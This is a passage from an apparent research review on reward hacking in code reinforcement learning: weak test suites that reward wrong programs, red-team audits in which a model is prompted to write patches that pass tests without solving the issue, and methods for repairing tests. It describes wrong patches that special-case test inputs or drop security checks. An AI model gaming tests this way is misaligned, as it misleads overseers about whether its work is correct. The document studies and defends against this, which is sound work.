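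| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Difference in disputed share between leaky and other tasks (points) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Groups with a reward in which every rewarded program was disputed | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

The second row shows that, for the Qwen model, the problem was concentrated in the 77 of 250 training tasks where the audit found leaks. Disputed programs earned 45.9% of the rewards on those tasks and 2.1% on the others.

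Tasks that leaked for one model also tended to leak for the others, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75 between models. An audit with one small model can therefore be useful for another, at least among models of this size.

The audit predicts where the two sets of tests will disagree but does not show which set is right. A faulty extra test, like those for task 267, raises both a task's leakiness before training and its disputed share during training, which strengthens the correlation between them. Someone still has to examine the leaky tasks before changing their tests.

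### Errors the models already made

Zhang argues that training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. Disputed programs reached their long-run share within the first few training steps. They also stayed varied. On the task with the most persistent problem, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A search of the disputed programs from all three models found no signs of deliberate tricks.

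The most direct evidence comes from the untrained models. Zhang chose 11 tasks where disputed programs repeatedly gave a characteristic wrong output during training. New samples from the three untrained models also included disputed programs. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the same wrong output was at least as common among these as among the trained models' disputed programs. On task 99, for example, 64% of the untrained models' disputed programs gave that output, compared with 61% of the trained models'. Two other ways of averaging gave 7 and 10 tasks instead of 9.

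This comparison has limited value for two reasons. On five of the 11 tasks (267, 639, 771, 781 and 806), most of the Qwen model's disputed programs had failed because of faulty tests, unclear descriptions or the time limit, so the outputs that Zhang traced on those tasks were often not real errors. The comparison also doesn't measure how often a model writes disputed programs. It shows that the models made the same kinds of errors before and after training, but they could have made them more often after training.

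GRPO gave the models an incentive to do so. In about one in eight groups where any program earned a reward, all the rewarded programs were disputed, so disputed programs received all of the positive advantage. The incentive was strongest on tasks where every accepted program in the initial audit was disputed. In groups on these tasks with both passing and failing programs, 94.6% of the rewarded programs were disputed, and only 14.9% of the groups contained any program that passed both sets of tests.

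A flat share is also weaker evidence on these tasks, because a share of about 95% has little room to grow. If the model passes more often overall, the number of disputed programs can rise even when their share of rewarded programs doesn't. In the longer Llama runs, disputed programs as a share of all programs rose by about 0.16 percentage points per 100 steps, by one estimate. A second estimate was consistent with no increase, and the rise came mostly early in training.

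Training could have made disputed programs more probable relative to comparable programs that passed both sets, without yet changing what the models usually wrote. Zhang also checked for this, matching programs by length, and found no clear difference in DeepSeek-Coder or Llama. However, the test could have missed a difference of up to 0.0024 in log-probability per token, which would make a 100-token disputed program about 27% more likely relative to its match.

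### How much a short run can show

The published counts imply that each step used two groups of eight programs, so each of the 250 tasks came up about three times in 400 steps and about six times in 800. In theory, a wrong program that receives full reward can displace a correct one through many small updates on the same task. Three visits allow few such updates, so the experiment is much better evidence about brief training than about training until the rewards stop rising.

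Zhang compared a reward that is too generous with one that is sometimes too strict, because the extra tests reject some correct programs. A more accurate suite might have produced a larger gain. However, Zhang also used the extra tests to grade all the models, which could favour the group trained on them if it learned the tests' conventions.

The overall average may also hide harm on certain tasks. The untrained Qwen model's audit found leaks in 47 of the 128 new MBPP tasks. On these 47, the models trained on the extended tests scored 1.60 points higher than those trained on the original tests, and they scored higher with all five seeds. On the other 81 tasks, the scores were almost the same. These results imply a gap of about 0.6 points across the new MBPP tasks, out of a total improvement of less than 3 points.

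This finding is exploratory because Zhang chose how to divide the new tasks only after seeing the data. Five tasks account for 60% of the difference, and without them the interval includes zero. To see how much the choice of grouping mattered, Zhang tried 106 possible definitions of a leaky group. After adjusting for that choice, the probability of a result this strong arising by chance was between 9% and 39%, depending on the method.

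The other models did not clearly reproduce the effect. The DeepSeek-Coder models trained on the original tests did 1.39 points better on leaky new tasks than those trained on the extended tests. Llama's difference was in the same direction as Qwen's but was too uncertain to count as support. The clearest harm was therefore that the training reward overstated how often the models solved their tasks.

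### Stronger tests for contest problems

Several teams report that stronger tests improve training, mostly on programming contest problems, which are longer and harder than MBPP's. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) generated tests for 26,600 contest problems. The share of passing programs that were actually correct was 11.22 percentage points higher with these tests than with existing ones. The team reports that training with the new tests also produced better models, both in reinforcement learning and in rejection sampling, where a model trains on its own accepted programs.

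*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes a closer comparison, because both groups used 16 tests per problem. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on either the original tests or newly generated ones and evaluated it on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The new tests led to larger and longer-lasting gains on medium and hard problems. But the researchers selected each group's 3,000 problems separately, using that group's tests to exclude problems the model never solved. The software that ran the programs also varied, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

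In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3 32B, on tests designed to catch nearly correct programs. The model gained 3 points on LiveCodeBench, but the gain cannot be attributed to the tests alone because the training also gave partial credit.

Higher reward during training is much weaker evidence. *ATGen* (2025) compares models trained on tests from different test generators and presents a higher reward curve as a sign of a better generator. But each model's reward depends on the tests it trained with, so the curves do not measure the same thing. In the MBPP experiment, the reward curves differed by more than 8 points even though the models had almost the same ability.

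The main experiments in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measure test suites and do not train models on them, although the paper is sometimes cited on this question. The researchers submitted model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, a programming site with its own larger test suites. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% for hard ones. The paper says that better tests "promise to enhance" reinforcement learning, which is a reasonable expectation that its main experiments do not test.

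In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, Qwen2.5 14B trained with tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model improved about as much as a model trained with the dataset's verified tests. Model-written tests are often imperfect, so this result suggests that training can tolerate some errors in the test suite.

### Two experiments on real software projects

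The best evidence that stronger tests help comes from larger tasks, in which a model receives an issue (a description of a bug or missing feature) and writes a patch (an edit to an existing codebase) to resolve it. Hidden tests, usually written by the developers who made the original fix, determine the reward.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 such tasks that had already passed the usual checks. On 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong patch earned full reward. The team strengthened the tests for most of these tasks, then trained Qwen3.5 4B on 4,889 of them in two runs, one with the original tests and one with the stronger ones.

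After 200 steps, the model trained on the stronger tests solved 59.1% of held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real coding tasks. The model trained on the weaker tests never scored above 55.5%, even after 350 steps.

Training looked less successful under the extended tests. By step 250, the model had mastered 29.0% of its tasks, compared with 40.9% under the original tests. A task counted as mastered when all eight programs in a group passed, and the training software then permanently removed it. With weak tests, a task could therefore be removed even though the model had never solved it. Some of the benefit of the extended tests may come from keeping such tasks in training, as well as from withholding reward from wrong programs.

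In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a different result a month later with Qwen3.5 9B. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks, for both kinds of error, and counted a wrong test result only if they could reproduce it by running code. They then built several training sets of 512 tasks and trained the model three times on each. The table shows the average percentage of new tasks the model solved.

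| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, replacing those the model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with added tests against wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Adding tests against wrong patches made no detectable difference. The last two rows differ by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on Pro, both well within the variation between runs. In two runs checked directly, the model trained with the added tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model trained without them would have.

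The audit itself helped more. It mainly removed tasks whose tests reject correct patches, and scores rose by 2.4 and 2.7 points. One removed task was to add a warning about an outdated feature. The task didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original project. All eight patches in one group added a warning. The two that passed used the required sentence, and four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO then reinforced guessing the sentence correctly.

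*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar benefit from removing tasks with unclear instructions or tests that do not match the instructions. With this filter, an internal Qwen-Turbo model improved on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and performed about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The filter targets tests that accept wrong patches as well as tests that reject correct ones, so these results do not isolate the effect of accepting wrong patches.

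### What could explain the different results

The next table compares the three experiments that changed the tests while keeping the tasks and model the same.

| | Zhang | Zhang, Xu and colleagues | *Arctic-SWE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 1.5 billion | 9 billion | 4 billion |
| Type of task | Short functions | Changes to software projects | Changes to software projects |
| Tasks with known gaps that the new tests addressed | 77 of 250 | 143 of 512 | All 4,889 |
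| Runs with each set of tests | 5 | 3 | Apparently 1 |
| Gain on new tasks from stronger tests | 0.2 points | −0.1 and +1.1 points | At least 3.6 points at step 200 |

The largest gain came from the middle-sized model, so model size does not explain the pattern. Larger models may still find more ways to exploit weak tests. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can keep working as models improve, but these three experiments differ too much from one another to test that claim.

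Task length alone is not a sufficient explanation either, because two experiments on software projects had conflicting results, but it could contribute. Longer programs can be wrong in more ways that tests miss. Zhang cites a study of long coding tasks in which the verification gap widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

The share of tasks with weak tests fits the results better. The *Arctic-SWE* comparison used only tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong patch. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the added tests covered 28% of the tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that the original tests accepted. They lowered the reward by about 13 points on those tasks, or 3.6 points averaged over all 512. In the MBPP experiment, the extra tests lowered the reward by 8.4 points, but only about 4 of those points came from confirmed errors. The better tests therefore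 corrected only a small part of the reward in the two experiments without a clear gain.

Training also improved the *Arctic-SWE* model more. Even with the original tests, it gained about 8 points from a starting score of 47.4%, compared with a gain of about 2 points in the MBPP experiment. When training changes a model so little, a better reward can make only a small difference in points.

Chance could also explain the 3.6-point gap, because *Arctic-SWE* ran most of its comparisons only once. In the SWE-Gym experiment, repeated runs with the same data had standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. If the *Arctic-SWE* runs varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 to 3 points, so the gap would be suggestive but not conclusive. The model trained on stronger tests scored higher at every step that *Arctic-SWE* compared,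 but scores from the same run are not independent.

All three experiments may also understate the benefit, because the tests that grade the final models miss some errors too. This matters most for the two experiments on software projects, which graded models with the benchmarks' ordinary tests. A model that had learned to write fewer wrong patches would score no higher if those tests accepted the errors it had learned to avoid.

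## Finding and repairing weak suites before training

The published shares imply that the 77 tasks flagged before training, 31% of the total, produced about 90% of the reward for disputed programs in Zhang's MBPP experiment. Developers can therefore remove much of the problem by finding the weakest test suites and either repairing them or dropping their tasks.

To find a weak suite, developers run it on wrong programs and count how many pass. The wrong programs can come from three places:

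| Source of wrong programs | What it requires | What the result describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants of the reference solution | Only the reference solution | Whether the tests notice small changes | Models make other kinds of error |
| Samples from the model | Many samples and a way to tell which are wrong | Errors the model makes now | Misses rare errors and ones that appear later |
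| Another model trying to pass with wrong programs | A capable attacker and a way to confirm that its programs are wrong | Errors that the tests permit | The trained model may never make these errors |

Mutants usually require the fewest resources because they need neither a language model nor a second test suite. The share of mutants that pass the tests is a poor estimate of how many of a model's wrong programs will pass, but mutants can expose gaps that other methods miss. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applied the idea to 40 tasks that ask for scientific results, such as fitted parameters or maps. Rajan made 780 corrupted copies of the reference outputs, for example by scaling them or adding noise, and ran each through the task's grader.

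Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table with its key results missing. Language models attacking the same tasks exposed none of these five faults.

### Sampling the model's own programs

Programs sampled from the model show which errors the tests will need to catch at the start of training. A small sample can miss suites that leak only occasionally, but rollouts from the training run can reveal these leaks by serving as natural mutants, as they did for the 74 MBPP tasks where Zhang's first audit had missed leaks. All the tasks that the first audit had not flagged produced only about 10% of the disputed rewards, so the missed leaks were mostly small.

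Rerunning saved rollouts on a stronger suite requires no new samples, so developers can repeat the audit throughout training. Most of the effort goes into getting a stronger suite or finding some other way to tell which programs are wrong.

Programming contest sites keep failed submissions, which can be used to test whether a suite rejects wrong programs. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* for problems from the dataset that DeepMind built for AlphaCode. On 81 of 257 problems, the original tests accepted more than 5% of the submissions labelled incorrect. However, people wrote these submissions, and a model may make different mistakes.

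### Attacking the tests of larger tasks

Rajan tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from two Python projects. He asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue, and gave it the issue, the tests that a fix should pass and the start of the reference patch. Of the 127 patches Rajan ran, 25 passed, on 14 tasks.

A passing patch may be correct, because the attacker can actually fix the issue. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the reference patch, first as text and then by running both on a set of inputs. On three tasks, every passing patch was a copy of the reference patch. On the other 11 tasks, or 22.4% of the 49, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

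Rajan then gave the same prompt to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and also tried it without the excerpt from the reference patch. The table shows the share of tasks whose tests accepted a patch with different behaviour. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs.

| Attacker | Different on any input tried | Different on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
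| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the suite. If an audit reports 22.4% without naming the attacker, readers can infer little about how the suite will hold up against a better model.

The higher figures also overstate how many tasks accept a wrong patch, because two valid fixes can differ on unusual inputs. The last column is therefore safer to rely on. The last row is closest to training, since in both cases the model does not see the reference patch. In that row, 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing patches were the reference fix. When a fix is short, solving the issue may be the easiest way to pass, although the model may also have remembered some fixes from its training data.

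Rajan also checked whether the audit predicts which tasks other models pass. Across 134 published sets of SWE-bench results, the solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arises because the exploited tasks are easier to pass by any means. Sonnet 5.5 passed the tests on 32 tasks in its first run, and 28 of those counted as exploited. After Rajan accounted for this, the result of a single run could have been chance (p = 0.09), but the three runs combined gave modest evidence of a real effect (p = 0.014).

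### Wrong patches in published training data

An attack shows which wrong patches the tests would accept, but models may submit far fewer of them when they are trying to solve the task. On the DeepSWE benchmark, Sonnet 5.5 found a wrong patch that passes the tests for 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Rajan then examined 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on the benchmark's leaderboard and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The first figure is a share of tasks and the second a share of patches, and both are lower bounds, but the difference is large.

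The same check works on data that has already been used to train a model. The public release of SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, includes 5,016 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent at work. These trajectories were used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, and each was kept because its patch passed the tests. The tests therefore acted as a reward, even though the model was trained on selected examples instead of with reinforcement learning.

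Rajan checked 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix:

- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes, in the judgment of a language model that reviewed those 169.

A second model agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong and called another 32 wrong, so the rate could be anywhere from 6.4%, counting only patches both models called wrong, to 10.5%, counting patches either model called wrong. No person labelled any of the patches. The rate among all accepted patches would be slightly lower, because the 873 exclude patches identical to the reference fix.

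Some of the wrong fixes special-cased the exact input in the test. Others were incomplete or removed something important. One patch dropped two security checks from a login service, and another loaded only 400 of 589 components. In 15 of the cases the first reviewer called harmless, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

Rates were lower in two other public training sets, at 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Rajan's methods varied somewhat between the sets, so the ranking is uncertain. Auditing the NVIDIA sample cost $2.51 in model fees, which suggests price is no obstacle to checking a dataset before training on it.

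### Repair tests that reject correct programs

A suite can be repaired by adding a test that the wrong program fails and correct programs pass, but many tests written by models reject correct programs. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write tests to block attack patches on 11 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Because of a file mix-up, nearly all the targeted patches came from a later rerun of the attack instead of the audit itself, but a sound test should pass on the reference whichever patch it targets. Among six faulty tests that Rajan examined from another run, one imported a class from the wrong place and another required a function to do the opposite of what its documentation says.

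Under an all-or-nothing reward, any correct program that fails a single faulty test gets no reward. If a developer adds three unchecked tests to a suite, each with an independent 61.9% chance of being faulty, the chance that all three are sound is about 6%.

Running every new test on the reference patch removes these failures, but it does not show whether a test catches the wrong patch. Rajan's first version of the process used a language model to judge this. When Rajan later ran the tests, 16 of the 42 verdicts that could be checked were wrong, even after the faulty tests had been filtered out. In all 16, the patch that the judge had marked as blocked passed the new test. In a run without the filter, the judge marked 7 of 8 weak suites as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

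A later version ran each test on both patches and kept it only if the reference passed and the wrong patch failed. This produced a working test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan eventually found in the SWE-smith data. For the other 34, no test met both conditions.

New tests can reject patches other than the ones they were written to catch. On DeepSWE, Rajan ran the tests written for the 12 confirmed wrong patches on all 437 passing patches for the same tasks. The tests rejected those 12 and another 19 that nobody has reviewed. The 19 may also be wrong, or they may be valid fixes that differ from the reference, like the warnings that failed a hidden test in SWE-Gym only because of their wording.

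Manual repair is slower and does not fix every weak suite. For SWE-bench Pro V2, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 original tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan's attack still found wrong patches that pass the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

### Training models to write tests

A general-purpose model that writes many tests tends to write redundant ones. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked CodeRM-8B, a model trained to write tests, for 20 tests per HumanEval+ task. The first five accounted for more than 85% of the final mutation score. They then trained the model further with GRPO, using a reward based on mutants.

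MIST-RL writes tests one after another. It rewards a test that passes on the reference solution and kills a mutant that all earlier tests missed. It penalizes a test that kills nothing new, and this penalty grows as the suite gets longer. A test that fails on the reference solution receives a larger penalty and ends the sequence.

HumanEval's task 109 shows the kind of test this encourages. The function must decide whether a list can be sorted by moving items from its end to its start. One mutant skips the case where the list needs to be split after its first item. CodeRM-8B's tests include [3, 4, 5, 1, 2], which the mutant handles correctly. The trained model wrote [2, 1], which exposes the error.

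On HumanEval+, training raised the mutation score from 45.5% to 74.0% and cut the average suite from 7.6 tests to 6.1. On MBPP+, the score rose from 61.1% to 70.3%. When the team stopped distinguishing new kills from repeated ones in the reward, the HumanEval+ score fell to 65.1%, and when they removed the growing penalty, the suites more than doubled in length.

The tests' ability to pick out correct programs improved much less. The team had Llama 3 8B write ten programs for each HumanEval+ task and used the generated tests to choose one. The trained model's tests led to a correct choice on 48.8% of tasks and CodeRM-8B's on 45.7%, a difference of five tasks. The difference was two tasks when there were 20 programs to choose from. A third model, Qwen3 14B, had a much higher mutation score than CodeRM-8B (58.7%), but its tests led to a correct choice less often in both settings. A higher mutation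 score is therefore not enough to show that one test writer would supply a better reward than another.

In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the whole suite at once. Mutation score makes up 80% of the basic reward, and the share of tests that pass on the reference makes up the other 20%. A suite also earns a bonus unless another suite in its group has a higher basic reward with no more tests, or fewer tests with at least as high a basic reward. The bonus favors short suites without fixing in advance how many mutants an extra test must kill to be worthwhile.

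Ordinary GRPO would give every test in a suite the same credit. Ockhamareto adjusts each test's credit according to how many mutants it is the first to kill. If three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants, the average is 14, so the first test gains credit in proportion to 26 and the other two lose credit in proportion to 12 and 14.

The team compared this method with its own version of MIST-RL. Both used Qwen3.5 4B, and the comparison counted only the first five tests in each suite. For CodeContests, the faults were people's incorrect submissions instead of mutants.

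| Benchmark | Faults caught, untrained | Faults caught, MIST-RL | Faults caught, Ockhamareto | Tests used, MIST-RL | Tests used, Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnLeakedTestBench (library functions) | 14.5% | 31.3% | 49.9% | 4.67 | 2.60 |
| HumanEval+ | 69.1% | 74.5% | 81.6% | 4.94 | 3.10 |
| MBPP+ | 58.5% | 64.0% | 67.8% | 4.89 | 3.12 |
| CodeContests | 11.6% | 32.4% | 44.6% | 4.90 | 3.04 |

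The CodeContests row is the most useful for judging rewards because the tests from the model trained to kill mutants also caught more real mistakes. This suggests that the model learned more than the kinds of bugs the mutation tool produces.

However, many of the tests are wrong. On UnLeakedTestBench, only 68.8% of Ockhamareto's tests passed on the reference solution. With the same training, a larger model with 27 billion parameters reached a higher mutation score, 61.0%, but a smaller share of its tests were sound, 60.1%. This may be partly because the reward gives four times as much weight to killing mutants as to agreeing with the reference. Developers would need to filter these tests before using them to train a code-writing model.

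### Why coverage is a poor reward for test writers

Ockhamareto's reward gives no weight to coverage, because a model could achieve coverage with assertions that check almost nothing. For example, two tests that only require `grade(80)` and `grade(20)` to return something reach full coverage but kill none of the five earlier mutants.

Coverage can also favour easy inputs. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, rewarded tests in proportion to the branches they covered and found that the model concentrated on ordinary cases and overlooked boundary conditions. They replaced the straight-line reward with a curve that rises steeply near full coverage:

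reward = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

Here c is the coverage and α sets how steep the curve is. With α = 3, raising coverage from 90% to 100% adds 0.27 to the reward instead of 0.10. This increases the reward for covering rare branches, but the two empty tests of `grade` would still receive the maximum reward.

### Learning from programs that existing tests reject

Several teams reward tests for catching wrong programs written by a model, rather than mutants. The reward has to depend on both soundness, meaning that correct programs pass, and the ability to reject wrong programs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, found that rewarding soundness alone leads to trivial tests. When each test had to do both from the start, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost no reward for long periods. So they first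 trained the model to write tests that agreed with the reference solution, and moved on to catching wrong programs once about 75% of the tests were sound.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, they used the generated tests to choose among 16 programs for each contest problem in the TACO dataset. The chosen program was correct on 35.4% of problems for the model with two-stage training, compared with 27.3% for a model trained on a fixed set of examples. Part of the difference came from better programs, since the two-stage model also solved more problems with one attempt (24.1% versus 18.9%).

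In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write both a patch and a test for it. The reward for the test increased when it rejected wrong versions of the patch and decreased when it accepted a wrong patch or rejected a correct one. The share of correct patches among those the agent's tests accepted rose from 26.8% to 41.7%. More than half of the accepted patches were still wrong, so these tests would make a poor reward on their own.

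All of these methods use existing tests to decide which programs are wrong, so they are of limited value for repairing those tests. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, for example, a new test that accepts every program counted as correct earns one point for each program counted as wrong that it rejects. If it rejects even one program counted as correct, it instead loses a point for each program counted as wrong that it accepts.

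Suppose the existing tests accept three programs and reject five. A new test that accepts the same three and rejects four of the five earns +4. If one of the three accepted programs is wrong and the new test also rejects it, the reward drops to −1, so the method discourages a test that the suite needs. To avoid this, the programs used for training must include wrong ones that the original suite accepts, and these must be identified by some other means.

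### Checking new tests on correct programs

Empty assertions and wrong expected outputs are less of a problem if the model writes only inputs. EvalPlus gets the expected outputs from one reference solution, so it repeats that solution's bugs. Chambon and colleagues instead used the many correct human submissions for contest problems. A model wrote small programs to generate inputs, and the team ran up to ten of these submissions on each batch of 15 inputs. They kept a batch only if at least two submissions agreed on every output.

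Two solutions can agree on an unfair test, since both may accept an input that the problem forbids. The next table shows the results after the team added the generated tests to the original ones, before any further filtering. The last column is Youden's index, calculated from the other two. The two named problems come from a separate sample that the team examined by hand.

| Problem | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted | J |
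|---|---|---|---|
| train/103 | 32.9% → 0% | 100% → 98.3% | 0.67 → 0.98 |
| train/67 | 5.3% → 0% | 100% → 11.8% | 0.95 → 0.12 |
| Average of 257 problems | 8.3% → 2.1% | 99.99% → 90.0% | 0.92 → 0.88 |

The new tests for train/103 caught 26 wrong programs and rejected three that were labelled correct but turned out to have bugs. For train/67, the new inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time. On average, the unfiltered tests removed three-quarters of the false positives but rejected so many programs labelled correct that J fell slightly. The true J is probably higher than 0.88, because some of the programs labelled correct were wrong.

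The team then removed any generated test on which more than 20% of the correct programs exceeded the time limit, or more than 40% crashed or gave a different answer. The filter could remove only a limited share of a problem's new tests. A simpler rule requiring every correct program to pass would have discarded useful tests, such as those for train/103, which exposed errors in the supposedly correct programs.

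After this, the team dropped any problem that still looked unreliable. A problem stayed only if it had at least five correct programs, had lost no more than a quarter of the correct programs it started with, and had tests that accepted fewer than 5% of the wrong ones. Generating tests and applying these rules reduced the dataset from 3,928 problems to 3,061. The model could not repair some weak suites. In a sample of 50 problems, it produced no usable tests for ten, including four whose original tests accepted between 12% and 61% of the wrong programs.

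Each MBPP task has one reference solution instead of hundreds of submissions, so the same filter would need correct programs from another source. Programs written by several different models could work, except when an unclear description leads all the models to misinterpret the task in the same way.

Chambon and colleagues also trained three models on about 1,000 of the filtered problems, with and without the added correctness tests. On LiveCodeBench, the models trained with the extra tests solved 42.6%, 50.7% and 55.3% of problems with one attempt, while those trained without them solved 44.2%, 52.7% and 56.4%. The differences are too small to show that the extra tests did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. The team warns that strict filtering removes the problems with the weakest suites and leaves mostly those whose original tests were already adequate, which may explain the result.
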